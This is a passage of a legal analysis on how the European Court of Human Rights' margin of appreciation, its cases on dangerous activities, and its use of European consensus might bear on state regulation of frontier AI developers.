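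The Court has taken the approach furthest in disputes between privacy and press freedom. If national courts have balanced the two rights according to the criteria in its case law, the Court now requires "strong reasons" to replace their view with its own. In February 2012, in *Von Hannover v Germany (No. 2)*, it deferred to the German courts over holiday photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco. On the same day, in *Axel Springer v Germany*, it made its own assessment of a dispute over articles about a television actor's arrest and found a violation.

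This kind of deference is less worrying than a court's refusal to decide, because the state has to earn it. A government that wanted a wide margin for its AI policy would have reason to hold hearings, commission tests and put the question to a vote, and a court would defer little to a government that had never considered frontier systems.

The weakness of deferring to careful parliamentary debate is that the debate may rest on poor information. Developers hold most of the evidence about what an unreleased model can do. Members who debated for months on the basis of company press releases would have a good record to show the Court and might still be badly wrong. McGoldrick thinks the Court looks for substantive and credible discussion of the human rights issues, not for a particular standard of quality. That would not be enough for frontier systems. The Court would also need to ask whether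 the state had the power to get the evidence and had used that power.

Governments have written the margin into the ECHR. At a 2012 conference in Brighton, the member states adopted a declaration that referred to the margin seven times, by McGoldrick's count. Protocol 15, a 2013 amending treaty that entered into force in August 2021, added a recital to the ECHR's preamble. According to the recital, states have the primary responsibility to secure the rights and enjoy a margin of appreciation in doing so, "subject to the supervisory jurisdiction" of the Court.

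In an article on the protocol, Bates, a legal scholar at Leicester, quotes Jean-Paul Costa, another former president of the Court, suggesting that some governments wanted to compel it to exercise more self-restraint. The protocol's text does not go that far. It repeats both halves of the *Handyside* formula in the preamble, which guides interpretation but does not entitle states to win cases. The protocol may have mattered more as a political signal. *Judicial Deference Allows European Consensus to Emerge*, an article by the legal scholar Shai Dothan, cites scholars who think the Court had begun to restrain itself before the protocol was in force. The governments addressed their relationship with the Court again in the Chișinău Declaration of May 2026.

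### Are national authorities better placed?

The doctrine rests largely on the claim in *Handyside* that national authorities are better placed than an international judge. Tsarapatsanis treats this as an empirical question about the abilities of particular institutions, and finds that the Court can be worse placed, for example on economic and social policy. Some parts of the claim hold better than others for frontier systems.

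*Handyside* relied on local knowledge. English magistrates presumably knew more than European judges about what English parents thought suitable for a twelve-year-old. But whether a model can break into a hospital's network does not depend on which country assesses it. That question is closer to the "more objective" matters on which the Court left Britain less room in *Sunday Times*.

Host states do have a different advantage, which is access to developers. A government can send inspectors into a company on its territory, question the engineers and have its own specialists test a model, while the Court would be reading written submissions several years later. This is a good reason to defer to a host state on technical choices, such as which tests to require and how often, but only if the government has used its access. A state that has never inspected a developer knows little more than the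 judges do. The argument also does not apply to the many European states that host no frontier developer and depend on what others tell them.

Local knowledge still matters in deciding how much risk a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. Reasonable countries can reach different answers, and an international court has no special insight into the question.

That makes democratic authority the stronger argument for deference. The Court gives special weight to the national policymaker on general policy, where opinions in a democracy may reasonably differ. It would be odd for judges to overrule a parliament that had openly debated the risks of AI and decided to accept some of them. The argument is weaker if no parliament has decided anything. *Dickson* suggests that the Court should defer less when ministers have settled for an informal agreement with developers.

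The best-known criticism of the margin also concerns democratic authority. Benvenisti (1999), in *Margin of appreciation, consensus, and universal standards*, accepts some deference where a policy affects the whole population alike, because the majority that chose the policy also lives with it. He thinks deference is wrong where the majority's choice burdens a minority, because the ordinary democratic process has failed in those cases and an international court that defers to it abandons the people who most need its protection.

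Benvenisti's reasoning applies with more force to people abroad whom a frontier system might harm than to the minorities within a state he was writing about. Those minorities can at least vote and campaign, while people abroad can do neither in the host state. A British government that regulates a London developer lightly answers to British voters, many of whom may benefit from the investment, but not to the patients of a Portuguese hospital that loses its records.

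The doctrine also tends to assume that the effects of a national choice stay mostly inside the state. In *Handyside* that was roughly true, since an English ban on a schoolbook did not affect Danish children. The assumption fails for a model whose parameters someone can steal and run anywhere, and for an AI agent that can reach foreign networks from a company's servers. The host state gets the tax revenue and the strategic advantage, while other countries share the danger. When its government strikes a "fair balance" between the interests at stake, it leaves out some of the most important ones, those of people in other countries.

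The Court is not well equipped to correct this. It can hear complaints only from people within the jurisdiction of the state they complain about, and it interprets that condition fairly strictly. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024) it refused to hear a climate complaint by young people in Portugal against 32 other states, because the applicants were outside those states' jurisdiction. A Portuguese patient's complaint about British regulation of AI could well be refused for the same reason. So the Court may never decide how wide the margin should be in the cases where the argument for deference is weakest.

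### The charge that the margin is unpredictable

Benvenisti's other objection is that a standard that varies from state to state is hard to reconcile with the idea that human rights are universal. A related complaint is that nobody can predict how much room a state will get. *The Margin of Appreciation and the Jurisprudence of the European Court* (Brauch, 2004) argues that the doctrine threatens the rule of law and that the Court should abandon it and return to the text of the ECHR. Judge De Meyer, dissenting in *Z v Finland* (1997), called the margin "as wrong in principle as it is pointless in practice".

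Several votes support the critics. The Court split 11 to 9 in *Sunday Times* and 9 to 8 in *Animal Defenders*, and in the second case the judges disagreed even though they all accepted that the margin was narrow. So the width of the margin is a weaker guide to the result, for a government or a complainant, than the language of the judgments suggests. Lord Hoffmann, a former British law lord, also found the Court inconsistent. Unlike Brauch, he supported the doctrine, and he thought the Court had not taken it nearly far enough because it had been "unable to resist the temptation to aggrandise its jurisdiction".

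Robert Spano, then a judge at the Court and later its president, replied to Hoffmann in a 2014 article, *Universality or Diversity of Human Rights?* He argued that the Court was already moving into an "age of subsidiarity", in which it defers to national authorities that have seriously applied the ECHR and steps in where they have not. In later writing he has stressed that this depends on independent national courts. His reply is a fair answer on predictability for states, because a government can find out what it must do to earn deference. This approach helps the people at risk much less, since good procedure may still produce a weak rule. Follesdal, a political philosopher at Oslo, takes a middle position, defending deference where national bodies know more than the Court but wanting the doctrine specified more closely.

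The Israeli legal scholar Yuval Shany goes further than Spano and would extend the margin beyond Europe. In *Toward a general margin of appreciation doctrine in International Law?* (2005), he argues that international courts need some restraint to be legitimate and effective, much as national courts do when they review officials' decisions. He limits the claim to some categories of norms and would always leave the international court some power of review. This answers part of Benvenisti's objection, but it does not tell a court what to do when deferring to one state would expose people in another to harm.

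The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has rejected the doctrine by name. Shany's later paper, *All Roads Lead to Strasbourg?* (2017), explores whether the Committee nonetheless uses substitutes that work much like a margin. If it does, abolishing the doctrine in Strasbourg would not end the deference but would make it harder to see and criticise. McGoldrick argues that the Committee should adopt the margin openly.

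Born (2020) criticises investment tribunals, which settle disputes between foreign investors and states, for copying the European margin of appreciation without considering its limits. The same mistake could be made with the AI Convention, since its text already gives states a good deal of flexibility and some governments will be tempted to claim a margin on top of it. McGoldrick insists that the margin is an instrument of supervision and not of "surrender or abdication", but a conference of Parties that cannot find a breach would adopt the deference without the supervision.

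## What the Court has required of states that permit dangerous activities

A government that has allowed a dangerous activity to continue can lose its case even when it has a wide margin of appreciation. The Strasbourg cases closest to frontier AI are about airports, rubbish tips, mines, dockyards and oil licences. In most of them, a company or public body created a risk, and people living or working nearby complained that the state had done too little about it. The case most favourable to governments is about aircraft noise.

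### Night flights at Heathrow

In 1993 the British government changed its restrictions on night flights at Heathrow. Airlines now had a noise quota, which they could use for a few loud aircraft or a larger number of quieter ones. Eight local residents complained that the noise had got worse and that this breached Article 8 of the ECHR, which protects private life and the home. A seven-judge chamber agreed with them in 2001, because the government had made no serious attempt to measure the effect on their sleep or the value of the flights to the economy. Britain then took the case to the 17-judge Grand Chamber, which found no breach of Article 8 in July 2003, by 12 votes to 5.

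In *Hatton v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights reviewed the government's policy on night flights separately from the process used to make it. It allowed the government the wide margin usual for questions of general policy. The judges accepted that night flights probably helped the economy to some extent. They also relied on a study that found only 2 to 3% of people to be especially sensitive to the noise, and noted that house prices had held up, so those people could move away without losing money. For the decision-making process, the Court required "appropriate investigations and studies" but not complete data on every point. The government had commissioned the sleep study, published a consultation paper and limited each scheme to five years, and the Court thought these steps were enough.

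The applicants argued that the margin should not apply when the Court reviews the process, because an international judge is as able as a national one to tell whether a government has gathered the necessary evidence. This is a good argument, and it is even stronger for AI, where the evidence has little to do with local conditions. The Grand Chamber did not answer it directly.

Britain did lose, by 16 votes to 1, on Article 13, the right to an effective remedy. At the time, English courts could ask whether the scheme was unlawful or irrational, but not whether the extra noise was a justified limit on the residents' rights. A government could therefore successfully defend a lenient AI policy in Strasbourg and still breach the ECHR if its own courts lacked the power to examine that policy properly.

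*Hatton* would be an obvious precedent for a government defending light regulation of frontier developers. Britain argued in that case that its airlines would lose business to Paris and Amsterdam, much as ministers now worry about losing AI companies. But the majority assumed that the harm was modest and that people could move away from it, whereas moving house would not protect anyone from a model that breaks into hospital networks.

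### Danger to life and health

The Court reached a different result in a case about an explosion. On 28 April 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in the Ümraniye district of Istanbul and killed nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who lived in a slum beside it. An expert report had warned of this risk two years earlier. The city council had not installed a system to extract the gas, and it had opposed a district mayor's attempt to close the site through the courts.

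In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in November 2004, the government argued that the Court should not interfere in general policy on slums and waste. The judges accepted, citing *Hatton*, that Turkey had a wide margin of appreciation, but they unanimously found a breach of Article 2, the right to life. A gas-extraction system would have been effective without using an excessive share of public money, and Turkish regulations already required one.

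The judgment also lists what a state must do to protect people who live with a dangerous activity. The state's rules must cover "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity" and compel those involved to take practical precautions. The state must have procedures for detecting faults, and the public has a right to information about the risks. If people die, the state must start an independent investigation on its own initiative, and its courts must be able to impose criminal penalties where the findings justify them. The Istanbul court had given two mayors suspended fines of about 9.70 euros for neglecting their duties, without holding them responsible for the deaths. The Strasbourg judges found, by 16 votes to 1, that this was a second breach of Article 2.

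A state that did all this for frontier developers would come close to passing the test for effective oversight, since the list includes a binding duty, supervision and a penalty. The weakest point is the supervisor's independence, because the Court required investigators of deaths to be independent but did not expressly require the same of those who supervise the activity beforehand.

The judges added that telling the residents about the danger would not have been enough without practical measures to reduce it. A host state that required developers only to publish their test results could face the same objection, at least after the tests had revealed a threat to life.

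Governments often argue that they did not know of a danger. Malta did so in *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), a European Court of Human Rights case brought by men who had repaired ships at a state-owned dockyard and by the family of a colleague, Mr Attard, who had died of a cancer associated with asbestos. The government said that the dangers of asbestos had become known internationally only in the late 1970s, but the Court held that Malta knew or ought to have known of them by the early 1970s. The applicants had listed hundreds of publications on the subject going back to 1930, many of them in British medical journals, and Maltese medical training closely followed the British system. Maltese law also required a senior health official to keep up with such research and advise the government.

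Malta had introduced general workplace rules in 1987, but they did not mention asbestos and the authorities appear never to have enforced them. Asbestos-specific rules came only after 2000, when the applicants had left the dockyard or were about to leave. Meanwhile, the workers had received poor-quality disposable masks. The Court unanimously found a breach of Article 2 for Mr Attard's family and of Article 8 for the other men. It left Malta discretion only over how to meet its obligations.

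In *Brincat*, the judges noted that only 35 states had ratified the International Labour Organization's convention on asbestos, but said one could not infer from this that the dangers were still unknown. By the same reasoning, a host state could not treat the lack of binding international rules on frontier systems as proof that nobody understands the risk. However, the Court left open the possibility that a state could sometimes protect people through practical measures, without a specific law. A government that relied on voluntary testing could cite that passage, but it would have to show that the testing worked.

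### Uncertain harm and activities nobody licensed

The risk at Ümraniye was obvious by 1993, and doctors had studied asbestos for decades. Evidence about frontier systems is newer and more disputed, which makes *Tătar v Romania* (2009) a closer comparison. Vasile Tătar and his son Paul lived near a gold mine in Baia Mare that used cyanide. In January 2000 a dam burst and cyanide poured into rivers in central Europe. According to the Council of Europe's *Tătar v. Romania*, the government afterwards issued new permits that let the company keep storing chemicals behind the same dam. Vasile believed that the pollution had caused Paul's asthma.

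Before the European Court of Human Rights, Romania replied that a doctor had diagnosed the asthma in 1996, before the plant opened, and that the father and son had not attended two public debates in 1999. The two answered that the plant was already running by then and that the authorities had disclosed nothing about the risks. The judges did not find it proven that the mine had caused the illness, but they unanimously found a breach of Article 8. According to the ECHR Blog's *Environmental Pollution Judgment* (2009), they did so because Romania had not properly assessed the mine's risks, had kept the scientific studies from the public, and had let the work continue after the accident. The judges also referred to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying proportionate measures against serious and irreversible damage. InforMEA, a United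 Nations portal on environmental law, summarises the duty as one to assess the risks both when granting the permit and after the accident.

In each of these cases the state licensed the activity or ran it. A frontier developer may need no licence to train a model, so a government could argue that it has approved nothing. *Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025) weakens that defence. *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) describes how organised crime controlled an illegal waste business around Naples and Caserta for over thirty years. People dumped, buried and burned the waste on private land, in an area of 2.9 million residents known as the Terra dei Fuochi, the land of fires.

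Italy had not authorised the dumping in the Terra dei Fuochi, but the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach of the right to life (Article 2) because the state had known of the problem for years and had been slow to assess it, stop it and inform the public (*Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping put Terra dei Fuochi*, 2025). The Court did not require residents to prove that the pollution had caused a particular illness. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, singles out the judgment's focus on Article 2, since the Court has decided most pollution cases under Article 8.

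The European Court of Human Rights normally lets the losing state decide how to comply with a judgment. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), however, it told Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform within two years of the judgment becoming final. The Court will therefore specify institutions, and insist on independence, when a state has failed for long enough. It may be harder to persuade the Court to do this for a lawful industry that brings the state tax revenue and has so far hurt few identifiable people.

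### Climate change: aims and means

The fullest account of what a state may and may not decide for itself is in the Grand Chamber's April 2024 judgment in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland*. The applicants were four elderly Swiss women and an association of more than 2,000 others, who argued that heatwaves endangered them and that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Swiss law set a target of cutting emissions by 20% between 1990 and 2020, but the country cut them by only about 11%. Voters rejected a stricter law in a 2021 referendum, which left gaps in the rules for the years up to 2030.

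In *Hatton* the European Court of Human Rights declined to adopt a special approach for environmental rights. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), the Court decided that climate change needed one. A state has a reduced margin on whether to commit itself to combating climate change and on the aims and objectives it sets, but a wide margin on the means, such as whether to tax fuel, subsidise heat pumps or restrict cars. The Court reduced the margin on aims mainly because of the gravity of the threat and the general agreement among states, which had themselves accepted the goal of carbon neutrality.

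The wide margin on means has limits, and Bähr (2025), a lawyer for the association, lists the minimum steps the judgment requires. The state needs binding rules that can actually reduce the harm, and it must act immediately and set intermediate targets so that later generations do not carry a disproportionate burden. The rules must rest on a national carbon budget, which is the total emissions the country still allows itself. The state must also show whether it is meeting its targets, keep them up to date with the best available evidence, and act in good time. The Court assesses these steps together, so failing one is not automatically a breach.

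Switzerland had no carbon budget and had missed its own emissions target. JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024) reports that the judges found a breach of Article 8 by 16 votes to 1. They also held unanimously that Switzerland had denied the association access to a court, since Swiss courts had never seriously examined its complaint. The dissenter on Article 8, the British judge Tim Eicke, thought the majority had gone beyond the Court's legitimate role.

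The referendum made the case a hard test of the argument that judges should defer to democratic decisions. Eckes points out in *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism* that the Court anticipated this objection and replied that "democracy cannot be reduced to the will of the majority". Eckes thinks the judgment strengthened Swiss democracy, partly by giving associations better access to courts and obliging the state to quantify its fair share of the climate effort. That is plausible, because voters can judge a government's climate policy more easily if it has to publish a figure. In practice, progress has been slower. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, found the implementation still insufficient and asked Switzerland for a further report in 2026.

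### Assessing a project before it starts

In October 2025 a chamber of the Court applied this approach to a single decision, Norway's 2016 award of ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Norway had awarded them without first assessing the emissions from burning any fuel that companies extracted and exported. Greenpeace Nordic, another environmental group and several young people brought the complaint.

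In *Greenpeace Nordic v Norway*, the Court held that a state must carry out a timely and comprehensive assessment, in good faith and using the best available science, before it authorises a potentially dangerous activity. For an oil project, the assessment must quantify the emissions, including those from burning the fuel, and the authorities must check whether the project fits their legal obligations on climate change. They must also consult the public while all the options are still open. The Court nonetheless ruled unanimously for Norway. Norway had postponed part of the assessment until companies applied for the approval they need to start production, and the Court saw nothing inherently wrong with that.

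Postponing the assessment was tolerable because oil cannot be burned until it is produced. The same reasoning does not justify waiting until release to assess a frontier model, because the model can already do damage during internal use. To keep every option open, an assessment would have to begin before the company starts using the model, and arguably before it finishes training. If a government requires no permit at either point, it makes no decision to which the duty to assess could apply. A complainant would then have to rely on *Cannavacciuolo* and show that the state knew of the danger.

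### Bulk interception: a strict view of safeguards

The Court also divided the margin in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), a challenge to British bulk interception that campaigners and journalists brought after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. In bulk interception, intelligence agencies collect large volumes of communications from international cables and search them with selectors, such as email addresses. The Grand Chamber accepted that states have a wide margin in deciding whether they need such a system for national security, but allowed them much less room in running one. The system must have end-to-end safeguards: an independent body must authorise the interception at the outset, supervisors must watch each stage, and people must be able to obtain a review afterwards.

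Britain already had an independent commissioner and a specialised tribunal, and the judges valued both. They still unanimously found a breach of Article 8, because a minister had authorised the interception instead of a body independent of the government, warrant applications did not specify the categories of selector, and analysts could use selectors linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. Checks after the event did not make up for these gaps.

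*KlimaSeniorinnen* left the state little choice about whether to act on climate change but considerable choice about how, whereas *Big Brother Watch* let the state choose its interception policy as long as it included safeguards. Both judgments require the state to keep arrangements that allow someone else to check it. *Big Brother Watch* is only a partial guide for frontier AI, however, because the state itself was intercepting communications, and the Court is usually stricter about what a state does than about what it fails to prevent.

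### How the split would apply to frontier developers

The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 12 January, begins to apply these cases to AI. It comes from the Steering Committee for Human Rights, in which the member states' governments sit. Paragraph 72, citing *Brincat*, says that states generally have a wide margin over business activities, but that the margin narrows as the threat becomes more serious. A state must also justify, with detailed and rigorous data, any situation in which a few people carry a heavy burden for everyone else. Paragraph 73 concludes that states can expect some margin in regulating AI companies, but that it could be "significantly limited when AI systems present serious risks to human rights".

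The handbook is useful as evidence of what governments' own representatives accept, but it is not binding and is not meant to predict judgments. Elsewhere it goes further than the cases, saying that states must protect people through mandatory due diligence, effective regulation and oversight "throughout the AI lifecycle". Taken literally, that would cover training and internal use, but the handbook cites no judgment for the statement.

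Under the *KlimaSeniorinnen* approach, the aim for frontier AI would be a commitment to protect people from grave harm by these systems, at a level definite enough for an outsider to check. A government could not decide that the subject was not its concern. Countries could reasonably differ on the means, including whether to license developers or inspect them, which agency does the work, what tests it requires, and how far it relies on civil liability. The minimum steps are harder to transfer to AI, and the right-hand column below is an analogy that no court has drawn.

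| Minimum step on climate | Nearest equivalent for frontier systems |
|---|---|
| Set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify the remaining emissions | Define the harms developers must prevent and the level of risk the state accepts |
| Set intermediate targets | Fix the points, such as first internal use, at which a developer must show that its safeguards work |
| Provide evidence of progress | Obtain test results and incident reports, and check them |
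| Update the targets with the best evidence | Revise the requirements as models become more capable |
| Act in good time | Have the rules in force before the dangerous model exists |

The first row is the most difficult. Governments can measure carbon dioxide emissions in tonnes, and they had already promised to reduce them. There is no comparable unit for the danger of a model, and states have made no comparable promise about frontier systems. A court that looked for such a unit and such a promise could well conclude that states have a wide margin in setting their aims, too.

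*Öneryıldız* and *Brincat* are therefore a firmer basis for a complaint. They require only a serious danger that the state knew or should have known about, not a numerical target, and they lead directly to duties to regulate and supervise. A government that had received a developer's own warning about a model would be in much the same position as the council that had the 1991 report on the rubbish tip. If a government had avoided asking about the danger, the Court could find, as it did in Malta's case, that the government should have known.

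In *Vilnes v Norway* (2013), which the handbook cites, the Court found a breach because Norway had not made sure that North Sea divers could learn about the risks. It did so although the diving companies had treated their decompression tables as business secrets. AI companies might also object that their models are trade secrets. The handbook accepts that the ECHR protects intellectual property and that a state may have to balance it against the public's need for information. But *Vilnes* supports at least giving the regulator the power to see confidential test results, even if it does not publish them.

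### Who could complain, and about which state

These principles help only people who can get a case heard. The Strasbourg Court does not review laws in the abstract, so an applicant normally has to be a victim of the alleged breach. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court required intense personal exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection, and it found that the four women did not meet this test. The case went ahead only because the Court created a special rule that let the association sue on behalf of people affected.

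That rule may not extend to AI. In *Cannavacciuolo* the European Court of Human Rights rejected complaints from the associations and from individuals who lived outside the municipalities on Italy's official list of affected places. There would be no such list for a frontier model, because the model could harm people anywhere with an internet connection. If everyone is equally at risk, nobody can be identified as a victim until the harm has occurred.

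In *Balmer-Schafroth v Switzerland* (1997), people living near a nuclear power station wanted a court to review the extension of its licence. The judges held by 12 votes to 8 that the right to a court did not apply, because the residents had not shown they faced a serious, specific and, above all, imminent danger. The dissenters asked whether the local population had to be irradiated before it could have a remedy. The same question arises for an AI model that has dangerous abilities but has not yet caused harm.

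Later cases have softened the requirement. One of the men in *Brincat* had worked with asbestos without becoming ill, and he still received 1,000 euros for a breach of Article 8. In surveillance cases the Court sometimes lets people challenge a secret system without proof that it affected them, because otherwise nobody could challenge it. Internal use of frontier models is also largely hidden from the public, so the comparison is reasonable, but the Court developed that exception for state secrecy and would have to extend it to companies.

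To prove causation, an applicant need not show that regulation would certainly have prevented the harm. The handbook gives the test as whether the state failed to take reasonable measures that had "a real prospect of altering the outcome". After an attack on a hospital, it would be hard to show that the intruder had used a particular company's model, and that a rule the state had neglected would have made a difference. The company and the intruder would hold most of the evidence. In *Tătar*, the Court found against Romania despite the missing causal link, but refused damages.

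For most people at risk, the main barrier is jurisdiction. In *Duarte Agostinho*, the Portuguese climate case, the Grand Chamber accepted that a state ultimately controls the emissions from its territory and that these contribute to harm abroad. It held that neither fact brought people abroad within the state's jurisdiction, because almost anyone in the world could then complain against any member state. It also rejected the complaint against Portugal because the applicants had not first used the Portuguese courts. The same gap in protection was apparent after the earlier cyanide spill at Baia Mare, which Hungary estimated had killed 1,000 tonnes of its fish. The successful applicants in that case lived beside the mine in Romania.

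A Portuguese patient harmed by a model from London would have a better chance with a complaint against Portugal than with one against Britain. Portugal could be at fault if it had left its hospitals badly protected or failed to enforce the rules on models sold there, but it has no power to inspect the London company before the model is released. A British patient could bring a complaint against Britain after trying the British courts.

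None of the judgments described here concerns a frontier system. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the Court found that the Moscow police had breached a peaceful protester's rights by using facial recognition to identify and locate him. Because the police used the technology themselves, the Court did not need to decide what a state must demand of a private developer. On that question, the handbook of January 2026 relies on cases about aircraft noise, asbestos and coal mining, and cites none about an AI company.

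## Counting agreement among states

If the Strasbourg Court had to decide what a state must demand of a frontier developer, it would probably look at what other European states demand. The Court uses European consensus, the degree of agreement among the laws of European states, to widen or narrow the margin of appreciation.

The judges first survey national laws on the disputed point, using the parties' submissions and the Court's own research. They may also consider treaties, the case law of other courts and the practice of international organisations, which Licht (2020) counts as sources of consensus. They then ask whether most states agree, or are at least moving in the same direction. The margin narrows if most states protect people better than the state before the Court does, and widens if states disagree. Consensus requires far less than unanimity, and the Court has never fixed how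 many states must agree.

### When states disagree

In *Vo v France* (2004), a doctor's mistake ended a woman's wanted pregnancy at nearly six months. The French courts held that a foetus could not be the victim of unintentional homicide, and she complained that France had failed to protect her unborn child's right to life. The European Court of Human Rights found no consensus on when life begins, either across Europe or within France, and left that question to each state. It held, by 14 votes to 3, that even if the right to life applied, France had not breached it, because she could have sued for damages.

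Part of the evidence came from another Council of Europe treaty, the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine. Its drafters could not agree on a definition of "everyone" and left the matter to national law, which the judges took as a sign of disagreement. A government could use the AI Convention in the same way to argue for a wider margin, even though the treaty is meant to protect people. Article 3(1)(b) lets each Party choose how to deal with private companies, so the government's lawyers could cite it as proof that European states have not agreed on how to regulate developers.

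Several judges in *Vo* thought the majority had drawn the wrong conclusion from the survey. Judge Rozakis and four colleagues argued that it showed the right to life did not yet cover the unborn, and that the Court should have said so. Judge Costa, joined by one other, thought the right did apply. He pointed out that the Court had always defined legal terms such as "civil rights and obligations" for itself, and he saw no reason for it to stop because philosophers disagreed. Goldman similarly argues in the *Harvard Human Rights Journal* that the judges failed in their duty by avoiding a controversial ruling.

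*Evans v United Kingdom* (2007) is closer to technology policy. Before cancer treatment that would leave her infertile, Natallie Evans had her eggs fertilised with her partner's sperm and the embryos frozen. The couple separated, he withdrew his consent, and British law then prevented her from using the embryos. In the survey, 24 states regulated fertility treatment by legislation and nine others through professional guidelines, decrees or general principles. In eight states besides Britain, either partner could withdraw consent until the embryo was implanted. Austria and Estonia let the man withdraw only until fertilisation, and in Hungary the woman could normally go ahead after a divorce.

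The Court found no common ground among states and allowed Britain a wide margin, partly because medicine was moving so fast. It held that the margin covered both the detailed rules and the decision whether to legislate at all. Britain won by 13 votes to 4. The ruling is a useful precedent for a government that has no law on frontier systems, since AI is moving at least as fast. But the judges also counted in Britain's favour the years of committees and consultation that preceded its law on embryos.

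In *Evans* the states had considered the question and reached different answers. Most European states have never considered what a company may do with an unreleased model, so their silence is not evidence of disagreement. If the Court treated silence as disagreement, each government that failed to legislate would strengthen the others' defence.

### When agreement does not decide the case

*A, B and C v Ireland* (2010) concerned three women who had travelled abroad for abortions because Irish law allowed one only if the woman's life was at risk. This time the European Court of Human Rights found a consensus. The first two women could have had an abortion on request in about 30 of the 47 states then in the Council of Europe. About 40 states would have allowed the first woman's abortion on grounds of health and well-being, and about 35 would have allowed the second's on grounds of well-being.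 Only three states had stricter laws than Ireland.

The first two women still lost, by 11 votes to 6. The majority reasoned from *Vo* that if states may decide for themselves when life begins, they must also have a wide margin in balancing the interests of the foetus against those of the woman. The majority therefore let states' disagreement about when life begins override their agreement on access to abortion. The judges also relied on the moral views of the Irish people and on the women's freedom to travel.

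A host state could copy this argument by conceding that most European states regulate the developers of powerful models, but saying that scientists disagree about how dangerous those models are. A critic could reply that the danger of a model is partly a matter of fact, which a government can investigate by testing, whereas no test settles when a person begins to exist. *A, B and C* also depended on moral convictions of a kind that few governments could claim to have about AI.

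The six dissenters called it "a real and dangerous new departure" to let a nation's moral views override a European consensus. Judge Finlay Geoghegan, who voted with the majority, objected to the survey. She thought the relevant question was how states balanced a woman's private life against a recognised public interest in protecting the unborn. The survey showed only what their abortion laws permitted, and nobody had established whether the other states recognised such an interest.

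The court ruled unanimously for the third woman because Ireland had no workable procedure for finding out whether she qualified for a lawful abortion. She had previously had cancer and feared that the pregnancy endangered her life. So even a state with wide discretion over its rules must make them work. A government that required frontier developers to reduce serious risks, but gave nobody a way to establish whether a risk was serious, would be open to the same criticism.

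### The DNA database

The case in which consensus helped the applicants most also involved a state that led the field in a technology. In January 2001, police in Sheffield arrested an 11-year-old boy, known as S., for attempted robbery and took his fingerprints and DNA. A court acquitted him that June. In March 2001, police arrested Michael Marper for harassing his partner and took his samples too. Prosecutors dropped the case after the couple reconciled. S. and Marper asked the police to destroy the material. The police refused because a 2001 change in the law let them keep it indefinitely, and the British courts upheld the refusal.

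The survey in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008) listed at least 20 other states that took DNA from suspects and stored it. Five had to destroy it automatically after an acquittal or a dropped case. Ten more had the same general rule with limited exceptions; Finland, for instance, could keep profiles for a year. France could keep them for 25 years, and Estonia and Latvia for certain periods. Only Britain expressly allowed the police to keep the profiles and samples of unconvicted people systematically and indefinitely. Within Britain, Scotland kept them only from adults suspected of violent or sexual offences, and for three years unless a court extended the period.

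The British government argued that its DNA database worked. By September 2005 it held about 181,000 profiles that the police would have had to destroy under the old law, and 8,251 of these had matched material from crime scenes, including the scenes of 109 murders. The government also argued that Britain was a leader in using DNA against crime, and that other states' rules were a poor guide for it because their databases were smaller and less developed.

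The judges accepted that the larger database had helped to detect crime, but they were not convinced that this required keeping everyone's records for ever. Most of the government's examples of success were matches with older crime-scene stains, which the police could have found by checking each new sample once. The judges rejected the vanguard argument because the other states had the same technique and had chosen to limit its use, and this "strong consensus" narrowed Britain's margin. Here they added their remark about the special responsibility of any state that claims a pioneer role in new technologies.

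The judges then examined the British rules. The power to keep material was "blanket and indiscriminate" because it applied at any age and to minor offences, and no independent body reviewed whether the police still needed the material. Volunteers could have their samples destroyed on request, although those samples would have been just as useful to the database. All 17 judges found a breach of Article 8. The authorities later destroyed DNA records of innocent people, according to the Council of Europe's *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008).

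The result depended on which states the judges counted. They compared Britain with states that had "functioning DNA databases". Of those 20 states, 15 (75%) required DNA to be destroyed as a general rule. If the judges had counted all 47 member states, the share would have been 32%, and the government could have called that a lack of consensus. Leaving out states with no database was sensible, because a state that stores no DNA has no reason to decide when to destroy it.

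### Can the pioneer principle replace a count?

The method of *Marper* leaves almost no states to compare on frontier systems. Britain hosts Google DeepMind, and France might count as hosting a frontier developer because of Mistral, depending on how close a company has to be to the leading models. No other European state has a frontier developer, and a comparison between one or two states cannot show a consensus.

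The pioneer principle helps in one respect, because under it a British government could not avoid comparison simply by saying that the rest of Europe is behind, as the UK tried to do in *Marper*. Nor could it easily claim more freedom because it developed the technology first. Without some such rule, the margin would be widest when a dangerous technology is new, only one state has it, and no other state has had reason to legislate.

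But the judges stated the principle after finding a strong consensus, so they did not have to decide how it would apply without one. On a cautious reading, the principle only answers the objection that other states are less advanced, and other states must still have rules to compare. On a bolder reading, being a pioneer is itself a reason for strict review. The wording favours the bolder reading, since it refers to "any State" and to new technologies in general, but the facts of the case favour the cautious one.

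The principle also does not specify the right balance. In *Marper* the judges had other guidance. The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty required states to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and a 1992 recommendation said that DNA samples should not normally be kept after the final decision in a case. Scotland had shown that a stricter rule was workable. Nothing so specific exists for frontier developers, in the AI Convention or elsewhere.

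A court could combine the pioneer principle with the duties from the cases on rubbish tips and asbestos, which required no consensus among states. Liability in those cases depended on what the state knew or should have known, and a pioneer has the best opportunity to know because the developer is on its territory. Its special responsibility could then be a duty to find out about the danger and to show a court what it found. This would extend the case law modestly, and the duty would not depend on how many other states had acted.

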